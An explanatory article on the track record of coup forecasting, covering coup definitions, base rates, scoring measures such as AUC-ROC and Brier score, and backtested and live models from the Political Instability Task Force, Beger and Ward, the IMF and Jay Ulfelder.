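# The track record of forecasting coups and detecting power grabs in advance

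## What it means to detect a coup in advance

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's own elite to remove the person who governs it. There have been nearly 500 since 1950, in about half of the world's countries. Political scientists have published statistical forecasts of coups since the 2010s, and intelligence services have tried to warn of them for much longer. Their record also has some relevance to AI safety. Plotters hide a coup until they are ready to act, and AI safety researchers worry about a roughly similar problem called hidden misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and its ordinary behaviour does not reveal them. How good the coup record looks depends a great deal on what counts as a coup and what counts as detecting one.

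### What counts as a coup

Much of the research starts from a list of coups compiled by the political scientists Powell and Thyne. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. Niger had one on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta across the capital for several hours. The definition applies even though General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the man they apparently wanted to remove, had himself taken power in a coup three years earlier.

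Under Powell and Thyne's definition, a coup must target the chief executive. They therefore do not count the Argentine military's removal of President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, because Frondizi himself stayed in office. The perpetrators must come from inside the state, which excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 but not the 1953 coup in Iran, which Iranians carried out with CIA help. The perpetrators need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to seize power in 1962 and failed because he could not win over the army. A definition limited to the military would miss cases like his and so overstate how often coups succeed. The act must also be illegal, so a Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008 was not attempting a coup. An attempt can count even if nobody dies.

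A successful coup is an attempt whose perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Tchiani's 2023 coup qualifies. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered testing instead whether the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing, but that test requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. This can be hard to tell in cases like Mauritania's 2005 coup, whose leaders later held elections and barred members of the military from standing in them.

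A plot is a coup that people have planned but not yet openly attempted. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can now say whether they would ever have moved. Powell and Thyne leave plots out, partly because the large news organisations often miss them and partly because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. (Some other datasets do include them: Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 281 conspiracies.)

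In a self-coup, a leader who came to office legally acts illegally to stay there or to seize more power. Powell and Thyne's example is Khaled el-Azm, who became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament, began to rule by decree and then tried to take powers the constitution did not give him. They exclude such cases because nobody is trying to unseat the executive.

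The broadest term is irregular leadership change, the removal of a leader against the state's laws and conventions, whether by coup, rebellion or mass protest. The fall of Ukraine's government in 2014 is an example. Powell and Thyne class it as a coup, while Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* says it looks more like a successful protest movement. Whether a forecaster who gave Ukraine a high risk of a coup that year was right therefore depends on which classification is used.

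### Which country, when, and whose plot

Someone who claims to have foreseen a coup may mean that they rated the country as prone to one, predicted roughly when it would happen, or knew of the plot. These claims require different evidence, and the July 2023 coup in Niger shows how much they can differ.

Niger was easy to identify as a country at risk of a coup, because it had seen coup attempts in 2010 and 2021 and was fighting two jihadist insurgencies. The date of the 2023 coup was much harder to predict. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), in *Political Fragility*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), write that the proximate cause was reportedly the firing of the head of the Presidential Guard. They call triggers of this kind "quite random and unpredictable" and do not try to model them. Detecting the plot would have meant suspecting that same commander,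 who took over and whose unit existed to protect the president, and no figure on growth, poverty or past coups would have pointed to him.

Niger's 2026 coup attempt followed a longer series of warning signs. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou recalls that soldiers at the Termit garrison mutinied in 2025 over living conditions and shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Later that year, a junior officer confronted a leading member of the junta over the conduct of the war. Both episodes suggested an army in trouble, but neither indicated when a coup attempt would come. Ben Hammou sees similar pressures in Burkina Faso and Mali, so the signs would not have singled out Niger either. He was also writing after the attempt, when it is easier to tell which grievances mattered.

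UNDP (2026), a study by the United Nations' development agency of the 2025 crises in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin, draws a similar line between structural conditions and short-term events. Guinea-Bissau voted on 23 November 2025, both main candidates claimed victory, and senior officers deposed the president within days. An observer could reasonably have called that fortnight dangerous without knowing of the plot or being able to name any officer in it. Conversely, an informer in one barracks can expose a plot in a country that no model ranks as risky, but the government learns nothing from this about the barracks next door.

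Foiled plots complicate every score in this field. Suppose a forecaster rates a country as high risk and its government then arrests the conspirators before they move. Powell and Thyne's list doesn't count this as an attempt, so the forecast is scored as a false alarm, even though the forecaster was arguably right. Good detection of plots therefore makes forecasts of country risk look worse. Researchers can't simply add the foiled plots back in, because some of the alleged plots never existed.

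### How often coups happen

Powell and Thyne built their list of coups from 14 earlier lists. After merging duplicates they had 1,259 alleged coups, and they rejected about 810. They included 171 cases for which they could find no evidence that anything had happened, and another 167 in which nobody had openly moved against the executive, most of them plots or rumours. Another 153 were rebel fighting and 52 were self-coups. The final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The total depends heavily on how a coup is defined, so two people who quote different totals may not disagree about any event.

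Cebotari and colleagues use an updated version of the same data. They count 491 attempts in 97 countries from 1950 to 8 September 2023, of which 49.8% succeeded. The frequency has moved a great deal over that time:

- In the 1960s there were 12 attempts a year on average, with a peak of 18 in 1966.
- In 2010–19 there were 3 a year, the lowest of any decade.
- From 2020 to September 2023 there were 15 in all, or about 4 a year, and all but one were in sub-Saharan Africa.

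About 80% of the countries that have had a coup have had more than one; Bolivia has had 23 and Argentina 20. Around 92% of coups took place under autocratic governments. These patterns make it possible to forecast country risk, since a list of poor autocracies with recent coups will predict coups better than chance.

At least four later events appear to fit the definition, which would raise the count from 491 to 495. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau that November. An attempt in Benin on 7 December collapsed within a day, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, and another attempt took place in Niger in August 2026. A failed attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024, which ADF Magazine mentions, would make 496 if its perpetrators came from inside the state. Either total fits the "more than 490" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups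 and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), but the update relies on news reports and may well omit some failed attempts. On their current data page, Powell and Thyne have coded the Niger attempt only tentatively, and they announce "substantial revisions" to the data in the coming weeks.

Even events already listed as coup attempts can be hard to classify. VOA's *By The Numbers*, using Powell and Thyne's data, counts 18 attempts in Sudan, while Cebotari and colleagues count 17. VOA's count includes the paramilitary attack of April 2023, which grew into months of fighting between two military factions and which many people would call a war.

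### How to score forecasts of a rare event

Most coup forecasts use the country-year as their unit, meaning one country in one calendar year. Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, who published forecasts for 2020 under the name Predictive Heuristics, tested their models on 2010–19 and found at least one coup attempt in 1.2% of country-years. This percentage, called the base rate, was higher over the whole period since 1960, but still under 4%.

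Take 160 countries and a base rate of 1.2%. About 2 of them (1.92, to be exact) will have an attempt in a given year. Now suppose a forecaster lists the riskiest fifth, 32 countries, and that 80% of attempts happen in countries on the list. An average year then looks like this:

| | Attempt | No attempt |
|---|---|---|
| On the list (32 countries) | 1.5 | 30.5 |
| Off the list (128 countries) | 0.4 | 127.6 |

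Recall is the share of actual events that the forecaster flagged, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event happened. Of the 32 cases flagged each year, about 1.5 are correct and about 30 are false alarms, so precision is just under 5%.

Such a list still has some value, because a country on it is 4 times as likely to have an attempt as the average country, and 16 times as likely as a country off it. An embassy can tolerate 30 false alarms when deciding where to review its evacuation plans, but a government deciding where to cut off aid, or a president deciding which officers to arrest, cannot. The list is also hard to trim. For half of the flags to be right, it would have to shrink to three countries and still contain the same 1.5 attempts.

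Accuracy, the share of all calls that turn out correct, is the wrong measure here because nearly all the cases are quiet. A forecaster who says "never a coup" about every country is right in 158 of 160 cases, or 98.8% of the time, but never warns anyone. The list of 32 is more useful, but it is only about 81% accurate.

Forecasters therefore prefer measures that do not give a high score to a model that never predicts a coup. The most common in political science is the AUC-ROC, the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve. The curve plots recall against the share of cases without a coup attempt that are wrongly flagged, as the list of flagged countries grows from none to all. The area under it is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen country-year with a coup attempt a higher risk than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores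 1. The list of 32, with no ranking inside or outside it, would score about 0.80 if ties count as half.

The AUC-ROC makes this list look much better than its precision of 5% does, because it compares the 30 false alarms with the 158 quiet countries, while precision compares them with the 1.5 hits. The AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all levels of recall. Guessing scores the base rate, so an AUC-PR value is hard to interpret without knowing that rate. Beger and Ward's test forecasts for any coup attempt scored 0.81 on the AUC-ROC and 0.047 on the AUC-PR, about four times the 0.012 that guessing would have scored on the AUC-PR. In a period when 4% of country-years had an attempt, 0.047 would be barely better than chance.

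Both of these measures look only at the order in which a model ranks countries. A model that gave every country ten times its true risk would keep the same AUC-ROC. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, checks the numbers themselves:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If no coup happens, a forecast of 90% adds 0.81 to the sum, and a forecast of 5% adds 0.0025.

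The Brier score can also mislead when events are rare. In the example, forecasting 0% for every country scores 0.0120, and forecasting 1.2% for every country scores 0.0119. The list of 32, with the correct 4.8% for countries on it and 0.3% for the rest, scores 0.0115. All three scores look excellent, but the useful list scores less than 3% better than the 1.2% forecast, which uses no information about any particular country. A Brier score for coups is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate.

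All of these are usually yearly scores, so they mostly measure country risk. A forecast for 2023 counts as a hit whether the coup comes in January or in December. For a single month, the base rate and the same list's precision both fall by a factor of twelve, the base rate to 0.1% and the precision to 0.4%, or one correct flag in 250. To improve on that, a forecaster needs information that changes from month to month, unlike a history of coups or a low income.

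Recall cannot be calculated for plots, because that would require a count of all plots, including those the conspirators gave up before anyone noticed, and nobody has such a count.

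## Statistical models of coup risk tested on past coups

Researchers have several times tested models of country risk on past coups. In such a backtest, they fit the model to earlier years and then check how it ranks countries in later years that were not used in the fitting. A backtest is easier to pass than a live forecast, which is published before anyone knows the outcome, because the modeller already knows what happened in the later years and this can influence which predictors go into the model.

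### How a model is built

Statistical models of coup risk are built from a table with one row for each country in each year. One column has a 1 if there was a coup attempt that year and a 0 if not, and the other columns hold possible predictors. Niger's row for 2021 has a 1 because soldiers attempted a coup that year. The predictors in that row are Niger's income, growth and type of regime in 2020, and the ten years that had passed by then since the previous attempt.

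Modellers use the previous year's values, a practice known as lagging, so that a model does not "predict" a coup from its consequences. Cebotari and colleagues found that growth, foreign reserves and tax revenue all fall in the year of a coup, but annual figures cannot show whether the fall came before or after the coup.

Lagging does not stop every leak of this kind. For its 2017 forecasts, Predictive Heuristics considered using the number of years until the next election as a predictor but decided against it. Data compiled later would list Ghana in 1966 as three years from an election, but the 1969 election took place only because of the 1966 coup. Including this variable would probably have improved the backtest a good deal, but it would have been useless for forecasting at the time.

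The modeller then divides the table by date. Beger and Ward fitted their 2017 model to data from 1960–2006 and tested it on data from 2007–16. A random division might put Niger's rows for 2009 and 2011 in the fitting data and its row for 2010 in the test data. That would make the test too easy, because most of the predictors barely change from one year to the next.

The simplest models are logistic regressions, which multiply each predictor by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. Many recent models are random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts country-years with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below some level and whether there was a coup in the last five years. Each is built from a random sample of the country-years, with only some of the predictors available at each step. Random forests can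 capture the effects of combinations of predictors. For example, Cebotari and colleagues found that weak growth goes with a higher risk of a coup when inflation is also high.

Missing data limit all of these methods. Predictive Heuristics should have had about 9,500 country-years of data for 1960–2016, but only about 6,700 had values for every predictor. The gaps excluded about 30% of the coup attempts since 1960, mostly because the World Bank had no income figures for the country. Many of the excluded country-years were from former colonies in the 1960s and 1970s, where one would most expect a coup.

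### The Political Instability Task Force model

Researchers had observed that one coup makes another more likely before these tests were done. Cebotari and colleagues cite John Londregan and Keith Poole's 1990 work on poverty and the "coup trap" for this observation. In 2010, the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, produced a model with a serious claim to forecasting accuracy.

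In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to forecast civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes" two years ahead. Most adverse regime changes are sharp moves from democracy towards autocracy, so a coup against an elected government can count, as Niger's did in January 1996. A coup in which one general replaces another usually does not. Their accuracy figures therefore do not measure how well the model forecasts coups, though later coup forecasters built on this work.

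The researchers found 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years, and 117 of them had usable data. Because there were so few events, they used the case-control method from medicine, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. For each country that became unstable, they randomly picked three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for instance, they compared its 1967 data with the 1967 data of three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971.

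After trying a large number of predictors, they kept four:

- **Regime type.** The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factional politics, where elections are competitive but flawed and rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy.
- **Infant mortality.** Countries at the 75th percentile had 6.6 times the odds of countries at the 25th.
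- **Conflict next door.** Having four or more neighbours with major armed conflicts multiplied the odds by 22.
- **Discrimination.** State-led discrimination against a minority roughly doubled the odds. It had no significant effect on regime changes taken alone.

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of conflict next door runs from 3 to 142.

The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets of instability and 81.8% of the stable controls. The paper is known for this "over 80% accuracy", which is easy to misread because onsets made up a quarter of the matched sample but fewer than 2% of country-years worldwide. In the sample, the model flagged about 158 cases, of which 94 were real onsets, for a precision of about 60%. Across all country-years, the same error rates would produce far more false alarms for each onset correctly flagged.

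Goldstone and colleagues ran that harder test too. They imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and used it to rank every eligible country in each year from 1995 to 2004, refitting it each year to past data only:

| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| All others | 3 | 992 |

The model had 86% recall and 7% precision, a similar pattern to the example of the 32 flagged countries. Niger was in the riskiest tenth for 1996.

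The imaginary analyst also had an advantage that no real analyst had in 1994. The weights came from past data, but Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003. Four of the 21 onsets provide a cleaner test, because the researchers added them to their list only after building the model. The model placed three of these in the top fifth and missed the fourth, Thailand in 2004, which is an encouraging result but rests on very few cases.

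### Why significant predictors can forecast badly

Academic studies of coups and civil wars usually report which factors are statistically significant, meaning that their association with the outcome is unlikely to be due to chance. A significant factor can still predict the outcome poorly. Suppose coups occur in 3% of country-years in poor countries and 1% in rich ones. With 5,000 country-years of each kind, the difference would be highly significant, but someone who predicted a coup in every poor country every year would be wrong 97% of the time.

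In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, a 2012 draft, Michael Ward (who later forecast coups with Beger), Metternich and colleagues tested how well a famous model by James Fearon and David Laitin could forecast civil wars. Many of the model's predictors were statistically significant. Ward and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 1999 and used it to forecast the 33 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009, letting each country's risk accumulate for as long as it stayed at peace.

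| Predict a war when the risk exceeds | Wars predicted correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 26 |
| 10% | 15 | 256 |

No threshold gives a good result. The strictest one produces no false alarms but misses 31 wars, and the loosest still misses more than half of them, while only about 5% of its alarms are correct. The same problem arises with coups, which are also rare and have causes that are present in many countries that have no coup.

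Goldstone and colleagues dropped predictors that were statistically significant if they did not help to separate unstable countries from stable ones. On their sample, Fearon and Laitin's predictors classified about 71% of onsets correctly, compared with 82% for the four in their own model. They also tested many causes that other scholars had proposed, including inequality, ethnic diversity, inflation, public debt and dependence on oil. None was significant once the four were in the model. A long list of plausible causes is therefore less useful to a forecaster than it appears. These factors may still be harmful, since a country's infant mortality may already reflect much of the predictive information in its inequality or debt.

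Neural networks, which can fit almost any pattern, did not forecast coups substantially better than a regression with only four predictors.

### Beger and Ward's random forests

Jay Ulfelder, one of Goldstone's co-authors, later published coup forecasts for each year from 2012 to 2015. Beger and Ward continued this work after he stopped, using models that cover only coups.

For its 2017 forecasts, Predictive Heuristics modeled successful and failed coups separately. For each outcome, it averaged the predictions of a random forest and a lasso regression, which automatically discards weak predictors. It then combined the two averages into the risk of any coup attempt. If a country has a 3% risk of a successful coup and a 6% risk of a failed one, and the two are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.94, or 8.8%.

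Tested on 2007–16, the combined forecast had an AUC-ROC of 0.806 and an AUC-PR of 0.052. (The table on the web page lists both as training scores, but according to the text, the combined forecast has none.) There were two to four attempts a year in that period, so guessing would have had an AUC-PR of roughly 0.012 to 0.025. The forecast's AUC-PR was therefore perhaps two to four times that of guessing. According to the page, most of the positive predictions are "still non-events".

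The random forest also predicted successful coups less well in the years after 2006 than in cross-validation on the years up to 2006. Its AUC-PR fell from 0.083 to 0.037. Part of that drop is due to coups becoming rarer, but the AUC-ROC, which the base rate does not affect, also fell, from 0.808 to 0.725.

The models behind the 2020 forecasts used random forests only and drew on more detailed data about leaders, ethnic politics and democratic institutions. Predictive Heuristics also scored its 2010–19 test forecasts separately for successful and failed coups (the last column divides the AUC-PR by the base rate):

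| Outcome | Country-years | Base rate | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | Times better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any attempt | 18 | 0.012 | 0.810 | 0.047 | 3.9 |
| Successful coup | 10 | 0.007 | 0.781 | 0.043 | 6.1 |
| Failed attempt | 9 | 0.006 | 0.800 | 0.021 | 3.5 |

The first row is less than the sum of the other two because one country had both a success and a failure in the same year.

The two backtests have almost identical AUC-ROCs, 0.806 and 0.810, but they provide only limited confirmation of each other because both include 2010–16 and therefore many of the same coups. The number of coups is also very small. With 18 attempts, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.12 on either side of the AUC-ROC, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. A difference of a few hundredths between two coup models could therefore be due to chance.

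A real forecaster would also have had worse data than the backtest, which used the completed figures. At the start of a year, some of the previous year's figures do not yet exist. Predictive Heuristics filled such gaps in its live forecasts by assuming, for example, that each country's regime type had not changed.

### The IMF model

Cebotari and colleagues may have the best result in a published backtest of this kind. They fitted a random forest to data on 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, using 55 predictors, each from the year before the one being predicted. To choose the model's settings, they fitted it to the years up to 2009 and scored it on 2010–11, then fitted it to the years up to 2011 and scored it on 2012–13, and so on up to 2019. They kept 2020–22 for the final test.

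In that test the model had an AUC-ROC of 0.878. Nine of the ten countries that had coups, all but Myanmar, were among the 25 with the highest predicted risk. Of those 25 countries, 36% had a coup, roughly seven times the rate of about 5% for all the countries.

But a cruder forecast would have done nearly as well. All the coups outside Myanmar took place in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 48 countries. Someone who called every country in the region risky and every other country safe would have caught the same nine coups and wrongly flagged 39 of the 182 countries without one. That gives an AUC-ROC of about 0.84, which is practically indistinguishable from the model's 0.878 given how few coups there were. Hindsight makes the region easier to choose, but not by much, because about two-thirds of the world's coups between 2000 and 2019 had already taken place there. The model's list of risky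 countries is half as long, which is a real gain but much less impressive than 0.878 suggests. The paper does not compare the model with any such simple rule.

The test was also easier than forecasting from the end of 2019 would have been. The model's prediction for 2022 used data from 2021, which included earlier coups in the same wave, and a recent coup is one of the model's strongest predictors. The list of 25 countries uses average risk over 2020–22 but counts coups up to 8 September 2023. Gabon therefore counts as a hit, although its coup came in August 2023, after the years the predictions covered.

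The paper appeared in February 2024, after all of these coups, and the IMF team writes that the surge prompted the research. The team did not fit the model to the later years, but it chose the 55 predictors knowing what had happened in the Sahel. Those predictors include coups in neighbouring countries, which turned out to be important for Niger. A modeller who can see the test results may end up with a model that suits that particular test, a danger Ward and colleagues call "second-order over-fitting". There's no sign that the IMF team did this deliberately, but the published scores can't rule it out. The remedy is to test the model on coups that happened after publication.

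Outsiders can't check the model's list against later coups because Cebotari and colleagues withhold the names of the 16 listed countries that had no coup, citing "understandable sensitivities". Soldiers have since seized power in Madagascar and tried to in Benin. The model would look considerably better than it did in 2024 if both countries were among the 16, and worse if neither was.

Even for the riskiest countries, the average predicted probability was below 20% a year. That is reasonable for such a rare event, but it means that the model never rated a coup as more likely than not. Cebotari and colleagues also acknowledge that it captured "structural fundamentals more than time-bound stressors", meaning that it was better at distinguishing between countries than between years. This fits the strong performance of the crude regional rule.

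The paper was not the first to apply machine learning to predicting coups, though it describes itself as the first its authors know of. Beger and Ward had used random forests for their 2017 forecasts, seven years earlier.

### Which predictors carry the weight

Recent coups, poverty, weak growth, a young population and the type of regime recur as predictors in these models, but their relative importance is much less clear.

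To rank the predictors, Cebotari and colleagues used Shapley values, which assign each predictor part of the gap between a country's predicted risk and the average risk. A predictor's contribution is the weighted average of how much the prediction changes when that predictor is added to each possible combination of the others. In their full sample, the share of older people in the population ranked first, with a smaller share meaning more risk. How recently the country had had a coup ranked second, followed by income, economic and political instability, conflict and the degree of democracy.

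Several of these predictors matter only over part of their range. Predicted risk stops falling once income passes about $2,500 per person at purchasing power parity, or once older people make up 5–6% of the population. Differences in income or age structure between two middle-income countries therefore change the predicted risk little. Economic growth is also a fairly weak signal. It averages a little over one percentage point lower in the year before a coup than in quiet times, or two points lower in poor countries, and many countries have a year that bad without a coup.

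A variable can be a strong predictor of coups without causing them. Young populations are concentrated in poor countries with weak governments, so a country's age structure may predict coups because it reflects these other problems. In its 2017 forecasts, Predictive Heuristics ranked the United States 103rd out of 161 countries for coup risk, well above almost all other developed democracies, because some of its models used infant mortality, which is high in the United States for a rich country. Infant mortality is a decent proxy for how well states function worldwide, but it can mislead about a particular state.

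Rankings also change with the choice of predictors. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, an undated LSE project by master's students that has not been peer reviewed, covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Its strongest predictor is the military's influence in government, which is more than six times as important as the next. A coup in the past five years adds about 10 percentage points to the predicted risk. Growth, inflation and poverty are weak predictors in this model, though they matter a good deal in the IMF model.

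The two results are not necessarily in conflict. Poor countries are often also ones where the army has a large say in politics, so a model can get the shared information from either predictor. The IMF's candidate predictors included troop numbers and military spending but no direct measure of the army's political influence, so poverty may have been a partial proxy for it. This might help explain the miss in Myanmar, where the constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for soldiers. Which predictor a model relies on hardly matters for forecasting, but a government or aid agency that wants to lower the risk has to know which one to change.

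The students also tried to measure sudden deterioration by comparing each country's risk with its own past average. Their example is Haiti in 2024. Its predicted risk was about 0.3, which they considered fairly low, but this was 1.57 standard deviations above its average, and they report a coup within weeks. One case is poor evidence for the method, though the idea is sensible. If risks followed a bell curve, about 6% of readings would be at least that high, so an alarm set at that level would flag around nine countries each year. Most of those alarms would be false, since the world now has only a few coups a year.

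### Models that go out of date

All of these models rely on future coups being preceded by the same conditions as past ones. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) by running the Political Instability Task Force model on other periods. They found that the model's accuracy varied substantially over time. It was highest in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and relatively poor in more recent years.

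Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, did not account for the whole decline. They also found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in another of armed conflict, so the problem is not limited to one set of four predictors. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a model's accuracy in one decade is weak evidence of its accuracy in the next, and the IMF model's test covered just three years.

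The IMF model provides evidence of such changes for coups specifically. In the model, economic instability and weak policies contributed heavily to coup risk from the 1970s to the 1990s, when many coups were in Latin America. Over the past two decades, the same factors have mostly lowered the predicted risk relative to the average for the whole period, and political instability has accounted for a larger share of the risk.

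In *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d'État*, Cincotta (2023) modelled the chance of a successful coup from a country's median age, adjusting for very small populations and heavy reliance on oil or minerals. Countries with young populations, especially those with a median age of 20.5 or less, were the most vulnerable both before and after 1990. But the risk fell sharply for countries of every age structure when the Cold War ended.

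A model fitted to both periods together is therefore likely to overstate today's risk unless another predictor captures the change. The AUC-ROC would not show this error, because young countries rank highest in both periods. To handle the break, Cincotta fitted one model to 1970–89 and another to 1995–2019, leaving out the years in between because they did not clearly belong to either period. This was easy to do in 2023, but a forecaster in 1991 would have had only the Cold War data and could not have told from them that the risk was about to fall.

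## Forecasts published before the event, by models and by crowds

Six months after Turkey's failed military coup of July 2016, Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, tested whether their model would have predicted it. Using only earlier data, the model ranked Turkey 26th out of 161 countries for coup risk. That is a respectable ranking, but as in any backtest, they already knew the outcome.

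A live forecast avoids this problem if the forecaster publishes the whole list before the event, so that others can count the misses and false alarms. Scoring it still takes years because coup attempts are rare. Turkey's was the only one in the world in 2016, so even a forecaster who did well that year had predicted only one attempt.

### Jay Ulfelder's yearly lists

Ulfelder ranked the world's countries by coup risk each year from 2012 to 2015 on his blog, Dart-Throwing Chimp. His 2012 list put Niger first, Guinea-Bissau second and Mali tenth, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Coup predictions* (2012). Soldiers took power in Mali that March and in Guinea-Bissau in April. Guinea-Bissau was an easy choice because its leaders had lost power irregularly in 2003 and 2009, but Mali had gone about two decades without a coup.

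Two of the ten countries had successful coups, a precision of 20%, which is very high for this field. The crude regional rule that nearly matched the IMF model would not have done as well, because a random pick of ten of the about 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa would have had only a 4% chance of including both Mali and Guinea-Bissau.

When people asked Ulfelder whether those two coups had begun a new wave, he replied that two events by April were about average for Africa over the previous decade and far below the six of 2008, The Christian Science Monitor reported. He was right about this too, as the rest of the 2010s were quiet.

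The 2013 list did much worse in its own year. Its top 30, published in a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, did not include Egypt, where the army removed President Mohamed Morsi that July. None of the top nine countries had a successful coup in 2013. They were, in order, Guinea-Bissau, Sudan, Mali, Madagascar, Mauritania, Guinea, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Niger.

But seven of those nine had a successful coup between 2020 and 2025, all except Mauritania and the Congo. Nine African countries had successful coups in that period, so a random pick of nine countries from sub-Saharan Africa would have included fewer than two of them on average. Of the nine countries that had coups, only Gabon was missing from the full top 30. The list was not designed to look that far ahead, and choosing the later period in hindsight makes the match look somewhat better than it is. Still,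 this is about the clearest evidence that a model can identify countries at risk of a coup but get the year wrong.

People who knew a country well could sometimes improve on its ranking. The blogger cplanicka (2013), in *Madagascar in the Top 5!... in 2013 Coup Risk Estimates*, who had lived there, thought fourth place was too high. Andry Rajoelina, who had taken power in 2009, had given his officers promotions and pay rises, and soldiers could expect similar favours from whoever came next. There was no coup that year. The same post also expected Rajoelina to delay the presidential election indefinitely, though, and Madagascar voted that October. (Soldiers did eventually remove Rajoelina, in October 2025, during a later presidency.)

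Ulfelder warned against reading the rankings closely, saying that the models "just aren't precise enough to sort countries that finely". Their estimates also depended heavily on recent events. Timor-Leste ranked tenth in 2013 largely because of recent coup activity, and Ulfelder expected its risk to drop sharply if it got through the year without another attempt. Egypt was outside the top 30 before its coup, but its estimated risk rose to 9% in the following year's list.

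Ulfelder forecast coups for 2014 by combining two datasets of past coups with over a dozen other variables and taking the simple average of two models' forecasts, according to Mic's *This Map Shows Where The Next Military Coup Will Likely Happen* (2014). The seven countries with the highest forecast risk were Guinea, Madagascar, Mali, Equatorial Guinea, Niger, Guinea-Bissau and Sudan. *A worrying map of the countries most likely to have a coup* (Fisher, Washington Post, 2014) lists risks of 26.5%, 23.9% and 22.7% for the first three.

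None of the seven had an attempt that year. This is disappointing, but it does not refute the forecasts. Even if the first three probabilities were exactly right and the events independent, there was a 43% chance that none of those three countries would have an attempt. Thailand was tenth at 10.9%, so the other four countries in the top seven must have had probabilities between 10.9% and 22.7%. On the same assumptions, the chance of no attempt in any of the seven was therefore between 15% and 27%.

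At least four events elsewhere in 2014 could count as coup attempts:

- **Ukraine, February.** This is the disputed case that Powell and Thyne class as a coup.
- **Thailand, May.** The army took power. Thailand was the only country outside sub-Saharan Africa in Ulfelder's top ten.
- **Lesotho, August.** The prime minister left the country after an alleged coup attempt and returned under South African police protection. A month later it was still unclear what had happened that day, according to Noyes (2014), in *Africa Watch*. Lesotho was 23rd on the list, as Moguldom (2014) pointed out at the time.
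- **Burkina Faso, October.** The president fell, and Early Warning Project's *2015 statistical risk assessment* (2015) counts this as a successful coup. Burkina Faso had been 27th on the 2013 list.

In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014), Ulfelder had written that the riskiest fifth of countries should contain nearly 80% of those with attempts, or three out of four. That fifth, about 32 countries, included Thailand and Lesotho, so recall was at least 50% (two of the four events), and higher if Burkina Faso had kept roughly the same rank. With two to four hits, precision was between 6% and 13%. These results are close to what the backtests suggested, but four events, two of them disputed, are too few to distinguish a recall of 50% from one of 80%.

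Africa Is a Country's *A year of coups* (2014) called the map "another pointless exercise" and noted that African countries were at the top "of course". The criticism is partly fair, since 29 of the 40 riskiest countries in 2014 were in Africa, as most people would have guessed. The lists were more useful when they distinguished between African countries, as in 2012.

### The Task Force's monthly models

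The Political Instability Task Force also paid for forecasts that could change from month to month. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) tried to forecast every irregular leadership change, not only coups. They had 45 cases between March 2001 and March 2014, of which 35% were classic military coups and 38% followed mass protests. Failed coups do not count because the leader stays in office.

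They used split-population duration models, which assume that most countries are in practice immune. An ordinary duration model assumes that every leader, even Norway's, will be removed irregularly if one waits long enough. The first part of a split-population model estimates whether a country is at risk at all, mostly from things that change slowly, such as income. The second part estimates when the event will come if the country is at risk, from things that change quickly, such as the number of protests.

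The model has to combine the two, because a long quiet spell is itself evidence that a country is immune. Write π for the initial chance that a country is at risk and S for the chance that an at-risk country would have stayed quiet for this long. Then

chance of being at risk now = πS / (1 − π + πS)

Suppose π and S are both 50%. The chance that the country is at risk then falls to a third. If an at-risk country has a 1.5% chance of an irregular change this month, the forecast for this country is a third of that, or 0.5%. Over six months at the same rate, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%, which is typical for a country near the middle of the published top 20.

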